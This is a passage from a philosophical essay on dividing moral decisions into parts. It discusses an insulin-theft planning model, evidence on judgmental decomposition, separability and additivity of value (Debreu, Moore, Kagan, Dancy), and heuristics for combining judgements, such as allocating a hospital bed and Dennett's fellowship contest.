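If the theories are tied, the model uses a procedure based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's "hypothetical retrospection", which evaluates each plan in hindsight from every possible outcome. An outcome counts against a plan if, according to one of the theories, another plan could have turned out better and was the better choice beforehand. The model adds up the probabilities of these outcomes to get the plan's "non-acceptability", then chooses the plan with the lowest total.

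Stealing scores 1.0, since every outcome involves a theft that Hal could have avoided. Waiting scores 0.84, his chance of dying before the delivery, and the lower score wins. This result is troubling because stealing would leave Hal and Carla each with a 25% chance of dying, while waiting leaves Carla safe but gives Hal an 84% chance. The procedure scores objections by how likely they are and ignores how serious they are, so a certain theft counts for more than a probable death.

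Kolker and colleagues then test a larger version, with 286 combinations of state and time. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin. He risks arrest on his way into Carla's house, and he can leave her a large or small sum of money. Carla has a 10% chance of dying in each step after she loses her insulin. They split the utilitarian theory into one theory about Hal's welfare and another about Carla's, and in some runs they add either the ban on stealing or a rule that allows stealing with compensation.

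To avoid examining every combination, the program uses a search method called AO*. It starts with a rough guess of how each theory would value each later state. It then extends the plans that still look promising, replaces the guesses with calculated values, and discards any plan that another plan beats on one theory and at least equals on the rest. The guesses are −0.4 for Hal if he waits, −0.1 for Carla if she loses her insulin, and no violation for the theories about stealing, because Hal can always choose not to steal. In searches of this kind, guessing too high is safer than guessing too low, because a low guess can lead the program to discard a good plan before examining it. AO* reduced the work only slightly here. In the runs without costs, the program still examined 243 of the 286 combinations.

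The table gives the results that Kolker and colleagues report for five rankings.

| Ranking of the theories | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, with an equal ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and the compensation rule equal, Carla's welfare below | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

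Hal now steals even when the ban has equal rank, which he did not do in the small version. Two differences probably explain this. His chance of surviving twenty steps without insulin is about one in 91 million, compared with 16% before. He may also die or be arrested before he finds the insulin, in which case he steals nothing and the ban does not count against that outcome.

Kolker and colleagues say that compensation partly reverses the rise in non-acceptability. But the run with compensation also ranks Carla's welfare below Hal's, and that ranking alone blocks some objections. A plan can also score zero even when someone is harmed. When Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal waits and almost certainly dies, but the ranking keeps his death from counting against the plan. Each run took less than a tenth of a second, but the number of possible histories can grow exponentially in larger problems.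 The researchers recommend their method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Evidence that dividing helps

The evidence on whether dividing a problem improves judgement comes from non-moral tasks, in which researchers can look up the right answer or wait for it. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying their estimates of several parts chosen by the researchers. The participants made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The researchers measured error as a ratio, so an estimate three times too high or three times too low had an error of 3.

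Dividing the problem improved estimates for five of the six large quantities (all above 3.5 million), though only three of the improvements were statistically significant. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. But dividing increased the error for three of the four small quantities, and one of those increases was significant. Direct estimates of how many Argentines moved to the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of 5, and divided estimates by a factor of 47. People disagreed about each part of that problem as much as about the total, so dividing it meant making several hard guesses instead of one.

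MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends dividing a problem only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the whole. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report that the review covered three studies with 15 tests and found that division reduced error by 42% when uncertainty was high. The siblings could use this method to estimate how often their father will fall. If he gets up twice a night and falls once in every 500 trips, he will fall about one and a half times a year. But if their estimates of the number of trips and the risk per trip are both 20% too high, the answer will be 44% too high.

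Structured assessments are closer to a moral decision because they combine several qualities into one verdict. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) describes how Kahneman changed the Israeli army's interviews of recruits in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six qualities separately, including sense of duty, energy and punctuality. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview, and combining that average with an intuitive judgement made after the scoring predicted it best.

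Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony apply the same idea to business decisions in their mediating assessments protocol. Decision makers choose a few key questions in advance, answer each one separately from the evidence, and discuss the overall decision only once they have all the answers, unless they find something that rules an option out. The protocol is meant to stop a strong first impression from influencing the other judgments. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted it thought it had improved several investments, but the authors say its quantitative effects will take years to assess.

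Reasoning from settled cases also has some indirect support. Green and colleagues describe a study in which experts forecast what people in real conflicts would decide. Forecasts based on similar past conflicts were right 60% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided judgement. The 60% applies only when the expert could name at least two similar conflicts and knew the closest one from direct experience.

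The siblings can reasonably apply these findings to factual parts of the problem, such as the risk of a fall. They have much less reason to expect better answers about the promise, because nobody can check how much weight it deserves. Scoring the parts separately might still keep the daughter's guilt from affecting her estimate of the risk, which would help regardless of how much the promise matters.

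### Who chooses the parts

In the estimation experiments, the researchers chose the parts and could detect a bad choice because it led to a wrong answer. In a moral problem, choosing the parts may itself be a moral judgement, with nothing to check it against. If the siblings score their father's safety, health and comfort separately but give the daughter's whole life a single score, the total will favour him. The insulin model also depends on such choices. In it, Hal can break into Carla's house but can't ask her for insulin or call an ambulance, and none of the theories addresses whether Carla has a duty to share.

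Defenders of dividing can reply that someone who judges the case as a whole also decides what to include, usually without saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that people often reason tacitly. If the daughter writes down her headings, her brother can point out that three concern their father's wellbeing and only one concerns her own. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony likewise argue that separate scores make it easier to review repeated decisions and find which assessments were misguided.

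This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it only gives a reason to write the division down, not to choose any particular one. It also depends on the people affected being able to see the division and change it. In one form of the ethical matrix, experts define the principles and say what each one requires, and lay participants only assign the weights. In another, the participants work out the requirements themselves, which gives them more to contest. The widower can't contest anything, so somebody has to do it for him.

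The siblings can test how much the choice of parts matters by each dividing the problem separately and then working through both divisions. MacGregor's review recommends something similar for estimates, where people can combine the results of several divisions into one figure. If both divisions favour the care home, the siblings needn't agree on the parts. If one favours the care home and the other favours staying with paid carers, they can't average the results, but they can look for the part that made the difference and argue about that.

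## When the parts can be judged separately

Two ways of dividing a problem can give different answers because one separates things that affect each other. The siblings can rely on separate answers only if the parts are separable, meaning that none affects the value of another. Decision theorists have defined this requirement precisely and worked out when people can score each part and add up the scores.

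### Separability and adding up

Suppose the siblings compare care homes on night staffing and distance. Let a and b be two levels of staffing, and c and d two distances. In a form of the condition that Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, applies to reasons, staffing is separable from distance if, for all such levels and distances,

(a, c) ≥ (b, c) if and only if (a, d) ≥ (b, d).

Here "≥" means "is at least as good as". If the siblings prefer a nurse who is awake at night to one on call when both homes are ten minutes away, they must also prefer her when both are an hour away. Every level of staffing must also be possible at every distance. If no distant home has a nurse awake at night, the siblings can't make the second comparison.

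This condition concerns only which option is better. To add up scores, the siblings need numbers that fit the additive form

V(x) = v1(x1) + v2(x2) + … + vn(xn).

Here x is an option, xi is how it turns out on part i, vi(xi) is the score for that part, and V(x) is the total. If V ranks the options correctly, the parts are separable, because the scores for any parts on which two options turn out the same cancel out when the siblings compare the totals.

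The reverse doesn't always hold. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a consistent ranking of all the options has an additive form if at least three parts matter, each part can vary continuously and independently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and every group of parts is separable from the rest. With only two parts, the trade-offs must also be consistent with one another. Suppose raising staffing from low to medium exactly offsets a change in the home's distance from middling to far, and raising it from medium to high exactly offsets a change from near to middling. Then raising it from low to high must exactly offset a change from near to far.

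Adding scores is harder to justify when the outcomes are uncertain. It then requires a stricter condition, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The ranking of uncertain options must depend only on the probabilities for each part taken alone. Suppose one arrangement gives a 50% chance that the father is safe and the daughter keeps her job, and a 50% chance that neither happens. Another gives a 50% chance that only he is safe and a 50% chance that only she keeps her job. He has the same chance of safety in both arrangements, and she has the same chance of keeping her job, so additive scores rate them equally. If the siblings prefer the second because it rules out losing both, additive scores don't represent their preferences.

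### Three relief measures

Checking the parts one at a time may not reveal that they are inseparable. Suppose a relief agency can fund two of three measures after a flood. Disinfecting the wells would save six people by itself, handing out water purification tablets would save five, and supplying tents would save four. If the agency scores the measures separately, it will choose the wells and the tablets. But four of the five people the tablets would save would also be saved by disinfecting the wells, so those two measures together would save only seven. The tents would save different people from either, so funding the wells and the tents would save ten.

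| Measures funded | Sum of separate scores | People saved |
|---|---|---|
| Wells and tablets (A and B) | 11 | 7 |
| Wells and tents (A and C) | 10 | 10 |
| Tablets and tents (B and C) | 9 | 9 |

Separate scoring picks the worst of the three pairs. Yet each measure passes the test for separability on its own, because adding it always saves more people. The test fails when the agency considers the tablets and the tents together, because which of them saves more people depends on whether the wells are included. Without the wells, the tablets save five people and the tents four. With the wells, the tablets save only one additional person, while the tents still save four. This is why Debreu's condition covers every group of parts and not just each part alone.

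The agency can fix the division by treating the wells and tablets as a single part, clean water. Funding both water measures uses the whole budget and saves seven people. Funding only the better one saves six and leaves enough for the tents, which save four more, for a total of ten. Brown (2014), in *The composition of reasons*, gives a similar account of how reasons combine. Several reasons form a further, complex reason, and their combined weight is the weight of that complex reason.

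Merging parts requires extra judgements, because the agency has to value each combination within the merged part. With only three measures, judging the parts separately saves few judgements. But if thirty measures fell into ten groups of three, and the groups didn't affect one another, the agency would need seven judgements per group, or 70 in all, compared with about a billion if any measure could interact with any other.

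### Nearly decomposable systems

Real problems rarely divide into parts that have no effect on one another. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a less strict case, the nearly decomposable system, in which links within parts are much stronger than links between parts.

Simon's example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Heat passes between neighbouring cubicles in the same room at a rate of 100 for each degree of difference, and between cubicles in different rooms at a rate of 1 or 2. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those within each room will be almost equally warm after several hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

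Simon concluded that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the whole building.

Simon noted that very few imaginable systems have this structure, but argued that it is common in nature and society. He made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. The daughter's time may be a similar exception in the siblings' problem. Nearly every arrangement uses some of it, so they may not be able to confine it to one part.

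Simon's account concerns how systems behave, and a system can be nearly decomposable in that sense even if the values at stake are not separable. For example, two flooded villages may have no contact with each other. But if giving one village everything and the other nothing would be unfair, the value of helping one still depends on what the other receives.

The same idea can be applied to value by writing

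V(x) = S(x) + I(x),

where S(x) is the sum of the separate scores and I(x) is what the interactions add or take away. Suppose I(x) always lies between a lowest value L and a highest value H. If people choose the option with the highest S(x), their regret cannot exceed H − L. No other option has a higher S(x), so a better option can be better only because of its interactions, and these differ by at most H − L. In the relief example, the interaction is −4 for the wells and tablets and zero for the other pairs. The agency's regret therefore can't exceed 4, and it is in fact 3. If H − L is smaller than the gap between the two highest sums, the separate scores pick the best option despite the interactions.

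When the values are fully additive and the acts don't compete for a shared budget, we can make n separate judgements instead of comparing 2^n − 1 combinations, and we don't need a heuristic to combine the answers. Simon illustrates how much work this kind of independence can save. Someone trying to open a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If a faulty lock clicks whenever any one dial reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500, because the person can set each dial without considering the others.

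A shared budget can make the choice difficult even when the measures' values can be added together. If all the measures cost the same, the agency can fund the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. If the costs differ, it faces the same kind of problem as the siblings with their £100 a week, and finding the best selection may take too long.

Strong interactions between parts can make separate scores useless. Suppose a vaccine spoils without a refrigerator, and the refrigerator has no other use. Neither saves anyone by itself, so an agency that scores them separately will reject both, even if together they would save fifty people.

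Heuristic decomposition is most useful between these extremes, when the problem is too large to examine as a whole but most of the strong links fall within a few small groups. Someone still has to decide which links to ignore, usually without proof that they are weak.

### Moore, Kagan and Dancy

The relief measures interact because they can save some of the same people. If each life counts equally, the agency can still find the total value by counting each person saved once. Some philosophers doubt that value adds up, even among things that are good in themselves.

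In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole whose value differs from that sum an organic unity. Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) introduces the question with a person's life and the days that make it up. If the value of a life were the sum of the values of its days, two lives with equally good days in opposite orders, one getting better and the other worse, would be equally good. But many people would prefer the life that improves. If they are right, the siblings can't measure how much their father's last years matter just by adding up how comfortable he is each month.

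*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) describes a view, attributed to Kant, that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. This view is harder to reconcile with separability because it makes the value of happiness depend on the person's character, so no fixed score for happiness can be right in both cases.

Kagan objects to a common way of testing whether a factor matters. James Rachels used it in 1975 to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. In one case, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the other, Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and inferred that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself in other cases either.

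Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that this inference assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) gives two of his reasons for rejecting the assumption. First, there can be another pair of cases that also differ only in that one is a killing and the other a letting die, but in which the killing seems far worse. If the inference were valid for both pairs, killing would be both worse and no worse than letting die. Second, Kagan asks why the factors should be added rather than, for example, multiplied.

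Kagan's first objection also applies to the method of considering one duty at a time. The daughter might try to judge how much her promise matters by imagining a father who is in no danger and asking how much worse it would be to move him if she had promised not to. If Kagan is right, her answer may not apply to her actual father.

Multiplication is less damaging to separability. If every factor has a positive score, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking. Schwarz similarly argues in *Is value additive?* that the real requirement is separability, and that people can use an operation other than addition if they change the scale for the parts. But multiplying negative scores can produce a ranking that isn't separable. Suppose virtue and happiness each score 1, vice and unhappiness each score −1, and the scores multiply. Happiness then improves a virtuous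 person's situation and worsens a vicious person's, so no change of scale can make the ranking additive.

Moore held that a part keeps its own value whatever whole it belongs to, even though the value of the whole may differ from the sum of its parts' values. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argues from a link between values and reasons that the value of the part itself can vary with its context. Dancy is also known for holism about reasons, the view that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. In one of his examples, borrowing a book from someone normally gives you a reason to return it to them, but not if you find out that they stole it from the library.

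*Two kinds of holism about values* argues that two assumptions can't both be true because together they imply an absurd view. Moore rejects the assumption that the values of the parts always add up to the value of the whole, while Dancy rejects the assumption that a part has the same value in every whole. The paper defends Moore's view, partly because letting the same part have different values multiplies values needlessly. On Moore's view, the siblings could keep a fixed list of scores and correct the total for each combination, whereas on Dancy's they would need to know the context before they could score anything.

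Keeling examines a model that adds up reasons for and against an act. Each factor i has a weight wi, and xi is 1 if the factor is present and −1 if it is absent. In one version, a person may do the act if w1x1 + w2x2 ≥ 0. In an example Keeling takes from John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but they are less of a reason together because the rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose the runner should go when both are present or neither is, but not when only one is. Heat without rain requires w1 − w2 < 0, and rain without heat requires −w1 + w2 < 0. Adding these inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no weights satisfy both.

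Keeling thinks defenders of the model can explain this case away, perhaps by saying that heat and rain matter only because of some more basic reason. He raises a different problem. Sometimes either of two factors is enough to justify an act, and sometimes both are needed. Either a fever or a fall might justify calling the father's doctor, while moving him might require both danger at home and a vacancy in a suitable care home. To fit either case, the model must give the two factors equal weight, so the sum is exactly zero when only one is present. The model can't fit both cases, because a sum of zero would have to justify calling the doctor but not moving the father.

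Letting the threshold differ between decisions would fit both cases, but Keeling argues that no plausible change to the model solves the problem. His argument is less of a problem for siblings ranking several arrangements, because they can choose the one with the highest total without deciding how high a total must be to justify an act.

### Finer parts, interaction terms and limited domains

One reply is that additivity seems to fail only because people have described the parts too coarsely. Zimmerman (2015) doubts Moore's principle itself in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*. Schwarz shows how a finer description could deal with apparent counterexamples. He likes cycling and listening to music, but not both at once, because he also cares about being able to concentrate on each. Similarly, Kant presumably cared about people getting what they deserve as well as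 about happiness and virtue. If we count desert separately, a vicious person's happiness can score well as happiness but badly on desert.

Even with a complete list, separability may not lead to additive scores. A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that the proof relies on restricted solvability. Roughly, this condition says that if one change to a part makes an outcome better than some target and another makes it worse, some change to that part must match the target exactly. If the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people, the possible values might form two separate ranges with nothing in between, and the condition could fail. Schwarz agreed that it might fail but was not sure how much this mattered.

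The relief agency could divide the problem more finely by listing the people each measure would save. The wells save six and the tablets save five, but four people are on both lists, so together they save 6 + 5 − 4 = 7. This total is correct, but the agency still has to choose between measures, and if many lists overlap, it may have to check a great many combinations.

Brown's more general defence of additivity also starts with the problem of overlap. Any statement A is equivalent to "A and A", so if values always added up, the value of A would equal twice itself, and every statement would be worth zero. Schwarz likewise thinks additivity should apply only to parts that don't overlap. Brown then proves that once people avoid double counting, they can match any values they give to complete outcomes with additive scores.

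In Brown's illustration of Kant's view, being virtuous and happy is worth 6, virtuous and unhappy 4, vicious and unhappy 2, and vicious and happy 0. The smallest parts are four statements, each ruling out one of these combinations. His formula gives −2 to "she is not both virtuous and happy", 0 to "she is not both virtuous and unhappy", 2 to "she is not both vicious and unhappy" and 4 to "she is not both vicious and happy". If she is virtuous and happy, the last three statements are true, and their scores add up to 6.

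This result makes additivity compatible with Kant's view, but it doesn't help anyone make a decision, because people must know the value of every complete outcome before they can work out the scores. The point of dividing a problem is to avoid judging every outcome as a whole. Brown sets aside the claim that the values of the parts explain the value of the whole, which he finds very implausible. He also thinks additivity is a substantial and doubtful claim when the parts can exist by themselves. A painting may be good because its two halves contrast, though neither half contains the contrast. Relief measures and care arrangements are more like the halves of the painting than like Brown's statements, since people can choose one without the others.

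A second reply is to keep the separate scores and add terms for the interactions. If a, b and c are 1 for measures the agency funds and 0 for the others, the relief example becomes

V = 6a + 5b + 4c − 4ab.

The last term corrects the total when the agency funds both the wells and the tablets. With thirty measures, the agency would need 465 numbers, one for each measure and one for each pair. Some corrections may be larger than the scores. In Stenseke's salad example, sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each score above 9 out of 10 but −10 together, so the correction would have to be below −28.

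Pairwise terms would still miss effects that arise only when three or more measures are combined. Even with the right numbers, finding the best combination is NP-hard in general once pairs can interact. Pairwise terms reduce the number of judgements people have to make, but people may still need a heuristic to combine those judgements.

The most modest reply claims separability only for a limited set of options. Keeling mentions a version for reasons, in which people add up only the reasons they can compare. The siblings could consider only care homes that are safe and within half an hour of the daughter's work. Among those homes, the value of a garden may not depend on the exact distance, even if it would depend on whether the daughter could visit at all.

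Small changes are also easier to treat separately. If value varies smoothly, the interaction between two small changes is roughly proportional to their product, so halving both changes cuts the interaction to about a quarter. The combined effect of an extra half-hour with a carer and slightly fewer working hours for the daughter may therefore be close to the sum of their separate effects. This approximation may not hold for a large change, such as moving their father out of his house.

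The siblings can test a proposed division before relying on it. They take two options that differ in only one or two parts, decide which is better, then change something the options have in common and compare them again. For example, they could ask whether their father would be better off in his own house or in a nearby flat, first supposing that his daughter lives with him and then that she doesn't. If the answer changes, they shouldn't judge where he lives separately from whom he lives with.

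## Heuristics for judging the parts and combining the results

Once the siblings have divided their problem, they have to answer each part and then combine the answers. The argument for using heuristics on the parts has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each part of a divided moral problem asks a narrow question.
2. The same narrow questions come up in problems that otherwise have little in common.
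3. When a question keeps coming up, people can test a rule for answering it and correct the rule.
4. When an overall judgement goes wrong, people can find the mistake more easily if they judged the parts separately.
5. So heuristics suit the parts of a moral problem better than they suit the whole.

The first two premises seem mostly true. Few families will face exactly the siblings' problem, but many have to judge whether an old person can safely spend the night alone. A rule such as "if he has fallen twice in six months, someone should stay with him" could help all of them. A simple rule also needs some regularity to exploit, and a narrow question is more likely to have one. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer describe a mental toolbox of simple rules, each suited to a particular kind of task. These rules lead to accurate decisions by exploiting how information is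 structured in the places where people use them.

The third premise is true of only some parts. Managers of airlines and clothing firms often treat a customer who has bought nothing for nine months as inactive. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, reports that this rule was more accurate than a complex statistical model. Researchers could test the rule by checking which customers came back. Carers can test a rule about falls in a similar way, but not the rule that a promise lapses once the person it was made to has forgotten it. They can compare that rule with their considered views about particular promises and revise whichever seems less secure. This would show whether their moral views are consistent with each other, but not whether they are correct.

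The fourth premise also needs a qualification. If the father moves and is miserable, his children can check whether they misjudged his wishes, the care home or the danger of staying in his house. They would have much less to check if they had relied only on an overall impression. But two errors can cancel out, and correcting only one of them could make the next decision worse. For example, the children might have overestimated how often he would fall and underestimated how badly a fall would hurt him.

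### Combining the answers

The main objection is that this argument leaves out the hardest step, which is combining the answers. The siblings could know how likely their father is to fall, what he used to want and how much the daughter can bear, and still not know what to do. Each of those questions may be common, but that mixture of answers may never have come up before, so nobody has tested a rule for combining them.

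Some moral conflicts recur, and communities settle on ways of handling them. Julmi (2023), in *Analysis and Intuition Effectiveness in Moral Problems*, distinguishes uncertainty about what to do from conflict between moral considerations. An employer who suspects an employee of stealing but has no proof is uncertain what to do but faces no conflict, because the employer has no doubt that theft deserves a penalty. An employer who wants to hire more women but has a better-qualified male applicant faces a conflict, but the people around the employer may already share a norm about whom to hire. Julmi reserves the term "ethical dilemma" for conflicts that no settled norm covers.

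Julmi argues that analysis works best when there is no moral conflict, that intuition is more suitable when there is one, and that combining the two becomes more important as uncertainty increases. On this view, the siblings might use rules for the parts and rely on their judgement for the final step. Kahneman's army interviewers improved their predictions in a similar way, but he could check the results against the recruits' later performance, whereas the siblings have no comparable way to check their decision.

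It seems right to object that testing rules for the parts doesn't provide a tested rule for combining them. People can still use simple rules to combine the parts, but these rules can give different answers even when everyone agrees about the parts.

### One bed and three patients

Suppose a hospital has one free bed and three patients who need it. P's need is urgent, but P is unlikely to benefit much and has not waited long. Q's need is not urgent, but Q is likely to benefit and has waited a long time. R is like Q, except that R has not waited long. The doctor has judged each patient's urgency, likely benefit and waiting time, and now has to combine these judgments. The table describes five ways to do this.

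| Rule | How the doctor searches | When the doctor stops | How the doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic choice | Compares the patients on the most important consideration, then on the next | When one patient is ahead | Chooses that patient |
| Elimination by aspects | Applies one requirement at a time | When one patient remains | Drops everyone who fails each requirement |
| Tallying | Checks every patient on every consideration | After the last check | Chooses the patient with the most points in their favour |
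| Satisficing | Opens the files one by one | At the first patient who meets a set standard | Chooses that patient |
| Following a default | Looks for an existing arrangement | On finding one | Leaves it in place |

Lexicographic choice gets its name from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first is the same. Take-the-best is a version of it for two options. A doctor who puts urgency first gives the bed to P without considering benefit or waiting time. A doctor who puts likely benefit first finds Q and R tied, and gives the bed to Q because Q has waited longer.

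The rule becomes less simple when the doctor uses scores, since a one-point difference in urgency may seem too small to decide who gets the bed. Suppose the doctor ignores urgency gaps of less than two points and decides those cases by likely benefit. Ahmed scores 7 for urgency and 3 for benefit, Beth scores 6 and 4, and Carl scores 5 and 5. The doctor prefers Beth to Ahmed and Carl to Beth, but also prefers Ahmed to Carl, who is two points less urgent. Whoever gets the bed, the doctor would rather have given it to someone else. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people's choices predictably form cycles under certain conditions, and examined how this depends on the way they process the options.

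Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972. Thaler and Sunstein illustrate it in *Nudge* with someone looking for a home, who first rules out homes more than thirty minutes from work and then those that cost over $1,500 a month. The person continues until one home is left or there are few enough to weigh up properly. This differs from lexicographic choice because every option that passes a cutoff stays in. If two patients score 9 and 8 for urgency and the cutoff is 7, the doctor keeps both and moves on to the next requirement, whereas a doctor choosing lexicographically would take the patient with 9.

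People often describe the method as starting with the most important requirement, in which case an urgency requirement would again lead to P. In Tversky's own theory, the order is partly a matter of chance, and an aspect with more weight is more likely to come up first. If u, b and w are the weights of urgency, likely benefit and long waiting, then

Pr(P) = u / (u + b + w) and Pr(Q) = (b + w) / (u + b + w).

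With weights of 3, 2 and 1, P and Q each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and R has no chance. If benefit comes up first, the doctor drops P, and then only waiting time can separate Q from R.

Tallying gives P one point, Q two and R one, so Q gets the bed. The doctor doesn't need to rank the considerations, but does need to decide what counts as one consideration. If the doctor divides urgency into "in severe pain" and "getting worse quickly", and P is both, P ties with Q. Some people seem to decide similar cases this way. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) covers choices between two patients who need a kidney. Its simulated decision makers followed rules that people had reported using, including tallying and thresholds.

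A doctor who satisfices, with likely benefit as the standard and the files in the order R, P, Q, opens R's file and stops. Across the six possible orders, R gets the bed in three and Q in three. P never gets it. (Gigerenzer and Dennett also use "satisficing" for choosing by shortcuts more generally.)

A doctor who follows a default gives the bed to whoever would get it if nobody intervened. That is probably Q if the hospital uses a waiting list, and P if emergencies automatically come first. Defaults can have large effects. Gigerenzer discusses a 2003 study of organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, which found that about 12% of people were potential donors in Germany, where they had to sign up, compared with 99.9% in Austria, where everyone was included unless they opted out.

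People's preferences don't fully explain these differences. In Denmark, 69% of people surveyed said they would be willing to donate, but only about 4% were potential donors. The Dutch authorities sent 12 million letters about donation in a country of 16 million people, with practically no effect. Johnson and Goldstein also asked Americans to imagine that they had moved to a new state and could confirm or change their donor status with no effort. More than 80% ended up as donors when being a donor was the default, and only about half as many when it was not. Gigerenzer suggests that people follow defaults partly because this helps a group coordinate. That may be a good reason to have a default, but whoever sets it still has to decide which patient it should favour.

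### Choosing between the rules

The fact that people use a rule doesn't show that they should. Gigerenzer (2008) writes in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* that heuristics explain behaviour and "are not normative ideals". The doctor therefore needs some other reason to prefer one of these rules.

One possible reason is accuracy. Hogarth and Karelaia calculate how likely several such rules are to pick the best option from a set, but their method requires a standard for which option is best. The doctors may be unable to agree on one, since someone who thinks urgency matters most will say that tallying failed when it led to Q.

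The doctor can still rule out R once all three files are open, because R has no advantage over Q in urgency or benefit, and Q has waited longer. Unless something else counts in R's favour, the only reason to choose R is that looking further would have taken too long. This could be a good reason with thousands of files, or if an hour's delay would harm every patient, but it is a poor one with only three files.

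Choosing between P and Q is harder. A doctor who always puts urgency first is assuming that even a small difference in urgency outweighs any difference in likely benefit. If the doctor tallies instead, a long wait counts exactly as much as an urgent need. Giving every factor equal weight is still a judgment about how much each one matters, though it can look attractive when nobody knows the right weights.

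Urgency and benefit also don't seem separable. An urgent need is normally a strong reason to treat someone because treatment can prevent something terrible. If treatment is unlikely to help P, the urgency gives the doctor much less reason to offer P the bed. The doctor could combine the two considerations by asking how much worse off each patient will be without the bed, and Q might then come out ahead. The doctor might reasonably put urgency first in an emergency department where treatment helps most of the urgent patients, but not on a ward where many of them are beyond help.

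Doctors also have to justify their decisions to the patients who don't get the bed. The Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition's *Research Report 2009-2010* lists goals besides speed and accuracy that matter in social settings, such as choosing an option that is morally defensible or can create a consensus. A hospital could announce in advance that it puts urgent cases first, and Q could check that it had done so. The hospital would find it much harder to justify to Q that it chose R because R's file happened to be on top. But patients and staff can agree on a bad rule, and their agreement wouldn't make up for the harm it did.

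### Dennett's fellowship contest

Dennett uses the example of a fellowship with 250,000 applicants to show what people do when they can't examine every option. A philosophy department has agreed to choose the most promising graduate student in the country, and every applicant has a right to equal consideration. Reading all the files would keep the department from teaching and use up the award money, so nobody would benefit.

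When Dennett put the problem to colleagues, they tended to settle on some version of the same plan:

1. Reject most applicants using a few quick checks, such as their grades, the number of philosophy courses they have taken, or whether their file is suspiciously light or heavy.
2. Hold a lottery among the rest to select 50 or 100 finalists.
3. Have a committee read the finalists' files carefully.
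4. Vote on the winner.

People think grades are a better sign of philosophical promise than the weight of the file, but not a reliable one. Dennett thinks the department should go straight to the lottery if it can't find any quick check it trusts. Using the lottery leaves part of the decision to chance, but the department is still responsible for the result.

Dennett accepts that this plan will probably miss the best candidate, and that some of the losers could convince a jury that they were better than the winner. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 25,000 applicants pass the quick checks and the lottery selects 100 of them. Even if the best applicant is among the 25,000, the chance that the committee reads their file is only 1 in 250. But there is a 63% chance that at least one finalist is in the top 1% of those who passed, and a 99% chance that at least one is in the top 5%. The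 plan is therefore a good way to find a strong candidate, though not the best one, provided the checks haven't removed most of the strong candidates and the committee can recognise those who remain.

The contest also suggests a way to limit the problem of combining the parts. The department uses crude rules to shorten the list and saves its careful judgement for the files that remain. The siblings could do the same by ruling out care homes without a nurse at night, then visiting the last two and discussing everything that matters about them. They would still have to weigh the considerations against one another, but only for two homes. However, they might rule out a home without ever looking at it, even though it was excellent in every other way.

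Dennett thinks the same pattern appears at every level of a decision. At the meeting to plan the contest, people make more suggestions than they can discuss in two hours. The chairman ignores some people who want to speak, others get attention because of their timing or volume, and a vote ends the discussion. Afterwards, members may say that they found the best procedure possible within their limits. Dennett warns that this could be a proud claim that no better procedure exists, or only an admission that nobody thought of one. He calls the move between the two the "Panglossian slide", after Voltaire's Pangloss, who believes that this is the best of all possible worlds.

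### Conversation-stoppers

Dennett compares good habits of thought to alert colleagues who each raise a different kind of consideration. Left alone, they would go on raising considerations and asking for justifications indefinitely, so he thinks people need conversation-stoppers, considerations that reasonable people will usually accept as a place to stop deliberating. His examples include "But that would do more harm than good", "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise."

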